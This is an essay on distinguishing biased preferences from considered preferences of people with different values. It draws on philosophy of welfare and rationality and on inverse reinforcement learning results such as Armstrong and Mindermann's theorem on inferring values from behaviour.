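# How to tell a biased preference from the considered preference of someone with different values

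## The question and the terms it needs

People sometimes want things that seem irrational to almost everyone around them. Such a preference may be biased, meaning that an error produced it. Or it may be a considered preference, which the person would keep after careful thought because their values differ from those of the people who find it odd. Telling the two apart is mainly a problem in ethics, where it bears on what is good for a person, but economists, psychologists and doctors face practical versions of it.

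Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, describes a disagreement with the philosopher Toby Ord in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006). Ord says he would accept a day of torture for ten years of happy life. Tomasik would "vehemently refuse" this trade, and his first reaction is that anyone who accepts it must be weighing it wrongly.

In a 2013 passage that he has since labelled somewhat out of date, Tomasik lists biases that may explain preferences he finds hard to believe. The person may be discounting the future, which means giving an experience less weight because it comes later. They may have a fact wrong. Other parts of the brain may be overriding what he calls "major hedonic subsystems", the parts that register how pleasant or unpleasant things feel. Or they may be deferring to social expectations. The list ends in "etc.", so he doesn't claim it is complete.

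Tomasik also allows that other people may be "wired differently enough" from him that they rationally prefer what he would refuse. Such people want different things because their minds work differently, and they have made no error. If someone chose the torture trade after careful deliberation, perhaps after trying some torture to see how bad it was, Tomasik says he might let that person go ahead. He doesn't explain in this passage how to tell which explanation fits a given person, and a bias and an unusual value can look the same from the outside.

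### Why the distinction matters

Preference utilitarians hold that the right thing to do is whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. If one of them arranged Ord's trade, it would benefit Ord if his preference is a considered one, but would put him through a day of torture by mistake if the preference rests on an error. An observer who turns the trade down on Ord's behalf only because they cannot imagine wanting it, however, has replaced Ord's values with their own.

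Few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that misinformed and self-defeating preferences are a problem for the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and that defenders of this view usually respond by filtering ("laundering") or refining preferences before counting them. If anyone other than the person whose welfare is at stake decides which preferences to filter out, the charge of paternalism (interfering with people for their own good) is hard to avoid.

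Welfare economists have the same difficulty, because psychologists have found that people's choices often depend on irrelevant features, such as the order of the options. Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?*, describes two opposite reactions to this finding. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler want policy to steer people towards choices that leave them "better off, as judged by themselves", which assumes that people have such a judgement even when their choices are inconsistent. Robert Sugden accepts the evidence of inconsistency and concludes that policy should respect people's choices whether or not a coherent preference lies behind them. Lawmakers who restrict a dangerous activity have to take a view on this for thousands of strangers at once, as does a surgeon whose unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion but is a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids it.

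### Preference, choice, report and feeling

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective in that "Ord prefers the torture trade" describes Ord and leaves open whether the trade is any good. Because it is also comparative, we learn little from hearing that Ord wants ten more happy years until we know what he would give up to get them. Grill, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, adds that a preference is an evaluation with all things considered, meaning the agent's overall ranking after every influence on it, which may include principle, prudence and passing impulse.

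A choice is something an agent does. On Grill's account, people choose whenever they act while believing they could have acted otherwise, so a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake has chosen beef without preferring it. People can also have preferences about things they can't choose. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may prefer one prize to another but can't choose which one to win.

A stated preference is different again. Tomasik points out that a speaker may be confused, misinformed or trying to fit in. A Jehovah's Witness might sign a form refusing blood under pressure from fellow believers while privately preferring to accept it. Ord's acceptance of the torture trade is only a stated preference. Nobody can offer him ten extra years, so he is reporting what he would choose, and a sceptic can doubt that report before doubting the preference itself.

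An experience's hedonic signal is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. This often matches what a person prefers; Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences match his selfish hedonic desires about 90% of the time. But a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling prefers to fast even though he feels hungry. Grill describes a diner who would enjoy the steak more but orders the salad out of concern for animals or for her health, and nothing about her seems biased. A gap between feeling and preference therefore doesn't prove error by itself, though some gaps may be errors.

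### Basic and derived preferences

Someone who believes that fluoride prevents cavities may prefer fluoride toothpaste to other kinds. If she stops believing it, she may well stop caring which tube she buys. Her preference for the toothpaste is a derived preference, one that rests on a belief about what the thing leads to. Her preference for healthy teeth is probably derived too, at least in part, since bad teeth hurt. Her preference for not being in pain is different. It doesn't seem to wait on any belief about what painlessness is good for, and so it is a basic preference, a preference for something in itself. (Philosophers often say "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for basic and derived.)

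The example suggests that we can roughly tell which kind of preference someone has by changing the belief and seeing whether the preference changes too.

The torture trade contains both kinds. Ord's willingness to be tortured depends on his beliefs about how bad the day would be, whether it would leave lasting damage and what the ten years would be like. It also depends on how he ranks that much suffering against that much happiness, and that ranking may be basic. If Tomasik and Ord differ only in their beliefs, at least one of them is mistaken about something. If they would still differ after agreeing on every fact, it is much less clear that either has made a mistake, or what the mistake would be.

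### Respecting, discounting and overriding

An observer faced with a preference that looks like a mistake can respect it, discount it, or override the person's choice. To respect a preference, in Grill's sense, is to believe one has some reason to satisfy it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. To discount a preference is to give it less weight, or none, in judging what is good for the person or what to do. This is unrelated to discounting the future. Tomasik, for example, discounts the preference of someone who claims that no amount of bliss could make up for a single second of torture. Taken at face value, that preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's, so Tomasik proposes to count it as extremely strong but finite.

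Overriding a choice means stopping the person from acting on it, or acting against it, which is a separate step from discounting it. Tomasik imagines being able to see that most of a person's neurons would accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, although the person says no. He feels sorry for those neurons but still would not force the kick on anyone. He argues that an observer's judgment may easily be less accurate than the person's own introspection, and that even accurate interference breeds resentment and gives authoritarian leaders an opening. He would be more inclined to intervene in the reverse case, to prevent a kick that someone wanted for the sake of the trip but that their neurons would dislike more than they would like the rides.

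One can also override a person's choice out of respect for their preference. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. He has chosen to cross, but he would prefer not to fall into the river. Mill thought that anyone could therefore seize him and turn him back without infringing his liberty.

Grill thinks Mill dismisses the man's choice a little too quickly. The man did choose to cross, and Grill thinks this gives others some reason to respect his choice, even though his wish to stay alive easily defeats that reason. To show that bare choices count for something, Grill describes a diner who is indifferent between two identical hummus wraps and takes the one on the left. A colleague who swaps it for the other frustrates no preference and does no harm, but the swap is still disrespectful. To show that bare preferences count,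 he describes a hiker who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones but has to borrow whichever jacket her companions hand her. She has no choice to make and wouldn't benefit from wearing the trendy one, but her companions still have some reason to lend it to her.

Grill's question is therefore what exactly one respects when one respects a person's will. He answers that there are three things, the choice, the actual preference and the true preference, and that they can pull apart. Actual preferences are the evaluations a person really makes, mistakes included. True preferences are the ones left over after a filter, which runs as follows:

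1. Take the person's actual preferences over matters that one's own conduct could affect.
2. Check whether they can all come true together, given the facts as they are and not as the person believes them to be.
3. If they can't, drop preferences until the rest can, losing as few and as weak ones as possible. The measure of strength is what the person would sacrifice to get the thing.

Oedipus prefers marrying Jocasta to marrying any other woman, and prefers marrying any other woman to marrying his mother. He sees no conflict, but Jocasta is his mother, so one of the two preferences must be given up. In a variant of Mill's unsafe-bridge case, the man believes that crossing the bridge is the only way to save his family, when nothing can save them. His strongest actual preference, to save them, favours letting him cross. Since crossing can't satisfy that preference, it is set aside, and his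 remaining preferences favour turning him back.

The filter only removes preferences. By contrast, most philosophers who write about "idealised" or "informed" preferences, and economists who write about "purified" ones, mean corrected preferences, which are what an agent would prefer without certain specified errors. These may include preferences for things the agent has never wanted. Grill worries that a fully informed and perfectly rational version of a person would be a stranger to the actual person.

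Because his filter is modest, though, it can let through preferences that rest on false beliefs. A preference for staying indoors to avoid an imaginary storm can pass as true, because staying indoors is possible. Ord's preference for the trade might pass in the same way, even if he had badly misjudged the torture, unless it conflicted with something else he wanted. Applying the filter also means taking a side on whose beliefs are false. Grill argues that a Jehovah's Witness's hope of living forever in an earthly paradise cannot come true. Without that hope, he argues, the wish to recover may outweigh the refusal of blood, so doctors have some reason to transfuse even against the patient's choice. A believer would insist that the hope can come true. Grill expects tolerant readers to object as well, and replies that the patient's choice and actual preference still count against transfusing.

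### Two senses of "rational"

Tomasik allows that other people may "rationally prefer" what he would refuse, and "rationally" has at least two senses. Structural rationality is consistency among an agent's own attitudes, whatever they are about, so someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not structurally rational. Substantive rationality is having the desires, beliefs and intentions that there is reason to have.

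Daniel Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that neither consistency nor fit with the evidence reduces to the other. They imagine Tom, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot. His brother Tim also believes that he himself is Superman and that Superman can fly, and he concludes that he can fly. Tim is more consistent than Tom but further from the evidence, because he became consistent by adding another false belief.

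Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, is the more useful example for preferences. Counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could use better. Fogal and Worsnip judge her substantively irrational because she lacks sufficient reason for the project. She becomes structurally irrational too when they add that she knows she must keep a running total but can't be bothered to, since she then intends an end without intending the means she knows it requires. If she kept a careful tally, her intentions would be consistent, but she would still lack sufficient reason to count the grass.

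In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip takes a moral case from Philippa Foot that shows the same split. Foot wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency", and that he need not be irrational at all. Worsnip agrees that the man is not inconsistent, but holds that gross immorality is substantively irrational unless the person could not have known better.

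That exception also matters outside morality, because it separates being mistaken from being irrational. Fogal and Worsnip describe someone who orders a gin and tonic and is served petrol that looks and smells like gin. Drinking it is a bad mistake, but the drinker is not irrational in either sense, because all the evidence pointed to gin. So someone can reason without fault and still have a preference that rests on a factual error.

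The structural standard is useful for judging other people's odd preferences because people with opposed values can apply it and agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a man who believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they will agree that the two conflict. They can't count on such agreement with the substantive standard, because judging that Talia has no good reason to count grass requires already having a view about which pursuits are worthwhile.

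Some philosophers would rather do without the notion of substantive rationality. John Broome reserves the word "rational" for the structural kind, though this dispute is at least partly about a word, since those who side with him still accept that people can lack good reason for what they do. Followers of David Hume disagree more deeply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a preference can be rationally criticized only for being inconsistent or resting on a false belief. A basic preference that fits with everything else the agent wants cannot be criticized this way, however bizarre it is. If the Humeans are right, a careful grass-counter who loves counting for its own sake has made no mistake. Their opponents think some things are not worth wanting, even for a person who wants them consistently and without false beliefs.

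On the structural reading, Ord could rationally prefer the trade as long as his attitudes were coherent. On the substantive reading, ten happy years would also have to be worth a day of torture, or at least his evidence would have to support thinking so. He and Tomasik disagree about whether the years are worth it.

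## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a value

Ord's choices alone put no limit on what he might value. To infer his values from his choices, an observer must also assume something about how his values turn into choices. For example, if he accepts every trade of this kind and the observer assumes he plans well, that looks like evidence that he values the happy years more than he minds the torture.

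Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choices alone cannot separate a bias from a value. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what an agent values from what it does. Most methods assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips. But people also err in systematic ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn about someone without knowing how rational that person is.

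### The theorem

They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- A **policy** is what the agent does. It assigns an action to every situation the agent could be in.
- A **reward function** is what the agent values. It gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
- A **planner** is how values become action. It takes in a reward function and puts out a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of their biases.

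A planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain a person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of acting on them would do exactly what the person does.

The setup assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation would add nothing. Yet for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always outputs the observed policy, and therefore fits every reward function.

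Take a woman who always chooses tea over coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations that work for any policy, and applied to her they look like this:

| Explanation | Score for tea | Score for coffee | Planner | What she drinks | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves tea and is rational | 1 | 0 | Take the highest score | Tea | Tea |
| She hates tea and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest score | Tea | Coffee |
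| She is indifferent and has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Take tea, whatever the scores | Tea | Either |

Changing the menu doesn't help us tell the explanations apart. If the café raises the price of tea and she still buys it, the rational woman thinks the tea is worth the money, while the anti-rational woman would rather have kept her money and drunk coffee. All three explanations fit everything she does, but they differ on what is good for her.

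Some ambiguity about values is harmless. Doubling the score someone gives every option changes neither their choices nor their ranking of the options. Other ambiguity goes away if the observer can assume that the person is rational and can watch them in enough different environments. Ambiguity about the person's rationality may remain however many environments the observer sees, and it can lead anyone trying to help to do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, the person might have a reward function on which the helper's loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

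### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The anti-rational tea-hater seems absurd, and it is tempting to reject her as needlessly complicated. Scientists whose data fit many theories usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing. By that measure the absurd explanations do very well, for the following reasons:

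1. Any explanation of the woman contains a recipe for her policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The habit explanation needs only that program, an instruction to put out its result whatever the scores, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. It is therefore close to the shortest explanation possible.
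3. The tea-lover's scores are also easy to write down from the policy: 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Her planner just picks the highest score. The tea-hater's explanation adds a minus sign to the scores and another to the planner.

Even if a psychologist had a complete and correct account of a person's values and biases, a second account would predict the same behaviour. It can be made by reversing every score in the first and reversing the planner to match. The two accounts would be about the same length, but in the second the person would want the opposite of everything they actually want.

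This argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like reversing a sign take little code. They also sketch a proof that the result still holds if a program's running time counts as well as its length.

They also conjecture that the correct explanation is noticeably longer than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone would have to include the strength of such effects for every choice they make. Even if the conjecture is false, we couldn't find the correct explanation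 by choosing the simplest, because the correct one would only tie with the absurd ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

None of this makes it likely that the woman hates tea. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. These include beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, for example that people mostly choose drinks they like. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) therefore states the theorem with a condition: without normative assumptions, nobody can learn from observation both how rational an agent is and what it prefers.

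We could ask the woman whether she likes tea, but her answer is another action and so part of her policy. If she hated tea and were perverse enough, she would praise it. Her answer becomes evidence once we assume that people usually know what they like and say so. That assumption is reasonable, but it can fail when someone is confused or wants to fit in, and Franklin and colleagues add that the wording of a question can influence the answer. Experimenters rely on a similar assumption when they ask people whether an earlier choice was a mistake, as does anyone who takes the woman's grimace at every sip as a sign of disgust.

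Looking inside an agent can also help us choose between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and she decides to call his bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. She calls either way. But if Alice were a computer program, we could inspect it to see whether it calls when its estimate of winning is high or when it is low, and whether it bases that estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner.

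Even then, we would have to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The approach also assumes that a true reward function exists, and some philosophers and economists doubt that people have one underlying their inconsistent choices.

### Inferring values and biases together

A year before the theorem appeared, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) how much an observer can infer by assuming a particular model of bias. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who allows only for random slips would conclude that this person prefers to smoke. Evans and colleagues wanted a method that could conclude otherwise.

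They assume that an agent may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55 now, so the agent takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 now and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100. A "sophisticated" agent foresees such changes of mind, unlike a "naive" one.

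The method starts with many possible agents that differ in their values, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendency to make random mistakes. It calculates how likely each agent would be to act as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which agents are most probable.

Evans and colleagues tried it on people walking to lunch on a small map. One walker sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd even for someone who wanted doughnuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Unless she is moving at random, the model infers that she is naive and gave in to temptation. That would mean she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Another walker takes a long way round to the café, perhaps to avoid passing the doughnuts. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading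 there without knowing it was closed.

The method differs most from counting choices when a walker goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the long route to the café once. The model then gives a 59% chance that he prefers the café. If temptation is left out, the model infers that he prefers doughnuts.

To find out whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with human judgement in three experiments:

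- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had shown signs of preferring the café before. These people gave their highest plausibility ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation, or avoiding it.
- They gave another 71 people no such background and asked them to explain the walks in their own words. False beliefs and plain preferences now came up more often than temptation. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk.
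- They showed 50 people the three lunches with two doughnut visits. Of these, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which the paper reports as a majority in line with the model's 59%.

That last result is weak. Even the paper's margin of 7 percentage points either way includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points if each person gave one yes-or-no answer. The other two experiments are better evidence that people explain odd choices by specific errors rather than random slips, and that background knowledge affects which error they suspect.

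Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the inferred values are correct, because the judges bring their own normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues call finding a different standard a priority for later work. They also assume that hyperbolic discounting is a bias, so the walker's "real" preference is by definition the undiscounted one. Someone who truly cared less about how they would feel an hour after lunch could walk the same routes.

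### Which assumptions are enough

Economists have long faced a similar problem, because they too infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that choices don't determine values even for an agent known to be rational, since the agent's beliefs and patience are unknown as well. On their count, a problem with only two situations and two options has eleven unknown quantities, while the agent's choices supply two numbers. An observer can make up the difference in several ways:

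- **Assume the values and infer the beliefs.** Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis servers want only to win the game, and inferred from where they aim what they believe about their chances. They attribute the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs.
- **Assume the beliefs are accurate.** Economists call this rational expectations. It leaves the values to be inferred, usually with a further assumption about them.
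- **Fix the value of one option in every situation.** Lee, Sudhir and Wang, studying people who read serialised fiction, set the value of giving up on a story at zero and measured everything else against it.
- **Change the environment.** Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that seeing an agent in two environments, where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, can reveal its values up to a constant.

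Each of these excludes the anti-rational tea-hater by assumption. Rawat and Rust add that researchers have done relatively little work on agents who are not fully rational.

An agent who is still learning is a partial exception. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries various kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. They assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who guesses that the viewer's latest choice is the best one will then do almost as well as the viewer. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding out *how much* more the viewer likes thrillers. A preference utilitarian would need to know that to weigh this preference against someone else's.

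We can infer how strong the viewer's preference is if we assume, more exactly, that they pick each option with a probability that depends in a known way on how good they currently think it is, and that these estimates become accurate over time. How often the viewer picks thrillers then indicates how much they like them.

Another approach is to learn how a person errs from cases where their values are already known, though someone still has to supply those values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach and applies the results to new tasks, assuming that people err in the same way there.

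The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to how one person might question another's odd preference. A robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations, then points out features they may have neglected and asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that the person's values stayed the same and only their attention changed. If Ord withdrew his acceptance after someone described the torture in detail, the same assumption would imply that he had overlooked something, even if the description had changed what he wants.

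### When the assumed bias is wrong

Suppose the walker who went for doughnuts twice prefers them, and took the long way to the café once for a change. An observer who is sure the walker is fighting temptation will conclude that he prefers the café, and might steer him away from the lunch he likes.

Rawat and Rust show that if an observer fixes the value of an option wrongly, the resulting model can still match every observed choice while getting the person's values wrong. The error may show up only when circumstances change and the person does something the model didn't predict.

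Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses people who are slightly mistaken about their task, or who choose more or less randomly than the observer assumes, and finds that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias in the observer's inferences. For example, if someone chooses more randomly than the observer assumes, so that differences in value between options affect their choices half as strongly, the observer will infer that they care half as much as they do.

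The size of these errors depends on what the observer gets wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. In experiments they review, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of bias can produce large errors in the inferred values, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues, whose work they also review, found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, if a woman takes tea every morning because the coffee machine is broken, an observer who thinks the machine works will conclude that she prefers tea.

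## Factual error and the preference an informed person would have

Suppose the woman who always orders tea does so because she believes coffee will damage her heart. Her doctor tells her, correctly, that it won't. If she switches to coffee, her preference for tea was derived from a false belief. If she keeps ordering tea, she either has another reason for it or just likes tea.

One way to test an odd preference is to correct the belief behind it and see whether the preference goes away. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would be unhappy, so getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her. Even subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she desires them, tend to accept this.

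Learning a fact can create a preference too. Sobel imagines that he has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

### Why the test is harder for basic preferences

With a basic preference, there may be no belief to correct. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

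People can still be ignorant about the thing they prefer. Friedman imagines an ice cream company launching two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander. She might prefer one to the other, but her preference wouldn't be informed until she learned that one was mint chocolate chip and the other Oreo. A taste for mint is about as basic as preferences get, but she needs to know which flavour is mint to act on it.

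Some of this information may be available only to people who have had the experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can fully know in advance what it is like to go to war or have a child, so people can't form informed preferences about these things by imagining them. Friedman replies that Paul demands too much. Someone who has never met a shark can rationally prefer not to be mauled by one, because they know enough about pain in general.

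The torture trade is a harder case than the shark. Most people need only know that torture is terrible to prefer a day without it, other things being equal. But to judge whether ten happy years would make up for the torture, Ord has to know roughly how terrible it is, and a modest error could change his answer. Trying some torture first, as Tomasik suggests, would help Ord judge this, but it might also traumatise him. If he then refused the trade, an observer would have to work out whether the experience had taught him something or damaged him.

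### Three accounts of the informed person

Full-information theories extend the test from one belief to everything relevant. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, summarises these theories as holding that a person's good is roughly whatever she would wish for herself if she completely understood her situation and her possible futures, with her imagination as well as her intellect. Sobel traces the idea to Mill, who thought the way to compare two pleasures was to ask people who have experienced both.

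Full-information theories are appealing partly because they make a person's good depend on something in that person. Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that it is otherwise unclear why people should care about their own good. The theories also seem to suit people with unusual values, since they add facts but leave what to want up to the person. Whether they really do this depends on the details, which differ between the three best-known versions.

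In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Nobody may praise, scold or reward them during the process, so that only facts and logic influence the desire. Suppose a man dislikes all dogs because one bit him when he was four. Whenever he sees a dog, he reminds himself that most dogs are gentle. If the dislike would fade after enough of this, it was irrational.

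An agent whose mind works differently would pass Brandt's test as long as the odd preference survived reflection. The man with the dog bite would also pass if his fear were too deep for reflection to remove, and Brandt counted such desires as rational. The test can therefore show that a preference depends on ignorance, but a preference that passes may still come from an accident like the dog bite.

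The economist and preference utilitarian John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". (Grill uses the term differently, for preferences that are always selected from the person's actual ones.) New facts and careful reasoning need not remove an unusual basic preference, so an agent who has one could easily meet the first two conditions.

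The condition about state of mind is the risky one. Most people would agree that it excludes panic and drunkenness, but someone convinced that no calm person could accept a day of torture will take Ord's acceptance as proof that he isn't calm. No unusual preference can pass a test applied that way. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, although a sadist may have all his facts right. Other philosophers object that what is good for a person is a separate matter from what is morally good (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*).

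Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) summarizes his view as holding that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

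The adviser is included because informed and uninformed people need different things. A person who knew everything about Rome would not need a guidebook, but would want their uninformed self to have one.

Railton's adviser starts from the actual person's psychology, so Ord's adviser might well tell him to take the trade. But an adviser could want someone to lose an odd preference for reasons unrelated to error. Talia, who counts blades of grass, might have an easier life if she wanted something her neighbours understood, and her adviser might wish this for her even if she had made no mistake about grass. To use the adviser as a test for bias, we have to know why the adviser would give the advice.

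Shemmer objects that an informed self can't reasonably want me to want something it would be irrational for me to want, so there must be some rational way for me to acquire the desire. This limits the informed self's advice to what it could reliably communicate to me. If Lonnie has every reason to think that milk will settle his stomach, it would be odd for him to stop wanting it before someone tells him otherwise.

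### Facts that change people without informing them

All three accounts concern what a person *would* want after learning certain facts. But facts can change people in ways that have little to do with what they learn. Someone who vividly pictured their companions' digestion at every meal might stop wanting to eat in company. Everything they pictured would be true, but that wouldn't show they had been wrong to enjoy eating with others.

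How a fact is presented also matters, as the philosopher David Velleman argued against Brandt. Ord could learn about torture from a medical textbook, a survivor's memoir or a film, and he might accept the trade after reading the textbook but refuse it after watching the film. Brandt wanted the facts to be ideally vivid, but it is unclear which presentation would be ideal. Watching enough films might even numb Ord to torture, and he might then accept worse trades than before.

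Defenders can reply by restricting which changes in preference count. Sobel holds that desires have authority when they are shaped by an accurate understanding of what the option would be like. A companion's digestion is not part of what dinner is like for the diner, so losing one's appetite over it would not reveal a mistake. The change produced by the numbing films does not count for a similar reason, since by the end Ord would understand torture less well than when he began.

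This is a good reply, but it makes the test harder to apply. The observer now has to judge both whether the person would lose the preference and whether they would lose it because they understood something. If Ord withdrew his acceptance and said, "I hadn't realised that I wouldn't be able to think about anything else," he would have named a fact he had missed. If he could only say that he could no longer face it, we would be less sure that he had understood something new.

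### Comparing lives from the inside

Another assumption is that one person could know all the options well enough to compare them. Sobel, who defends idealising against a different objection, argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this assumption makes the whole approach unworkable.

A woman might have to choose between life in a closed religious community and life as a touring musician. People who grow up in the community have never known any other life, and that is part of what their life is like. An adviser who remembers ten years on the road can't experience it as they do. We could imagine erasing the adviser's memory of the tour before she joins the community. But she would need both sets of memories back to compare the two lives, and the woman who remembers both is neither the believer nor the musician. It isn't clear that we can judge from her reaction to the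 remembered prayers how good that life was for someone who believed in them.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) connects the problem to the old problem of comparing two people's welfare. She cites Allan Gibbard's argument that the same problem arises when one person compares different lives of their own.

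The objection is weaker against smaller comparisons. In a later paper, Sobel describes how one might find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. The tasters should be equally hungry each time and clean their palates between flavours, and the order should vary so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. This works because tasting vanilla leaves a person much as they were. The torture trade falls between ice cream and the closed community. Ten more happy years might resemble years Ord has already had, but he couldn't undo the effects of a day of torture before making the comparison.

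Another option is to require less than full information. Fumagalli distinguishes *informed* preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgment about their options, from *ideal* preferences, which would require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He thinks the objections to full-information theories mostly count against ideal preferences. Nobody has to live every possible life to have an informed preference between two of them. The drawback is that a sceptic can always suggest one more fact that might have changed the person's mind, and Fumagalli allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice.

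### The informed self as a stranger

Even if a fully informed self were possible, it might have little to do with the person it is supposed to advise. Fumagalli quotes several philosophers and economists who make this point. Loeb doubts that the motives of someone so different could be relevant to the actual person's good, even when those motives concern that person. Tyler Cowen writes that a self with a radically different brain is a different individual. Rosati adds that the actual person might not grant the informed self's judgments any authority.

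Railton's idea of an adviser partly answers this. We ask what the informed Lonnie wants for the actual Lonnie, not for himself, so it doesn't matter if he has developed strange new tastes. But Loeb's doubt also applies to what the informed self wants for the actual one. An adviser who had lived through a thousand lives might find the actual person's projects childish and recommend something else entirely.

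A natural response is to require that the adviser keep the person's own aims. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the idea that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. But the adviser shouldn't have to keep every present motive, since a timid man may want to become brave. Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that ideals about what kind of person to be are part of what motivates a person. The timid man's adviser would then have to consider his wish for courage as well as his fear.

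The same requirement keeps us from attributing our own preferences to agents with a different emotional makeup. When Tomasik imagines a fully informed Ord, he may instead be imagining a fully informed version of himself, who would refuse the trade. To find out what Ord would want, Tomasik has to imagine changing what Ord knows but not his basic emotional makeup.

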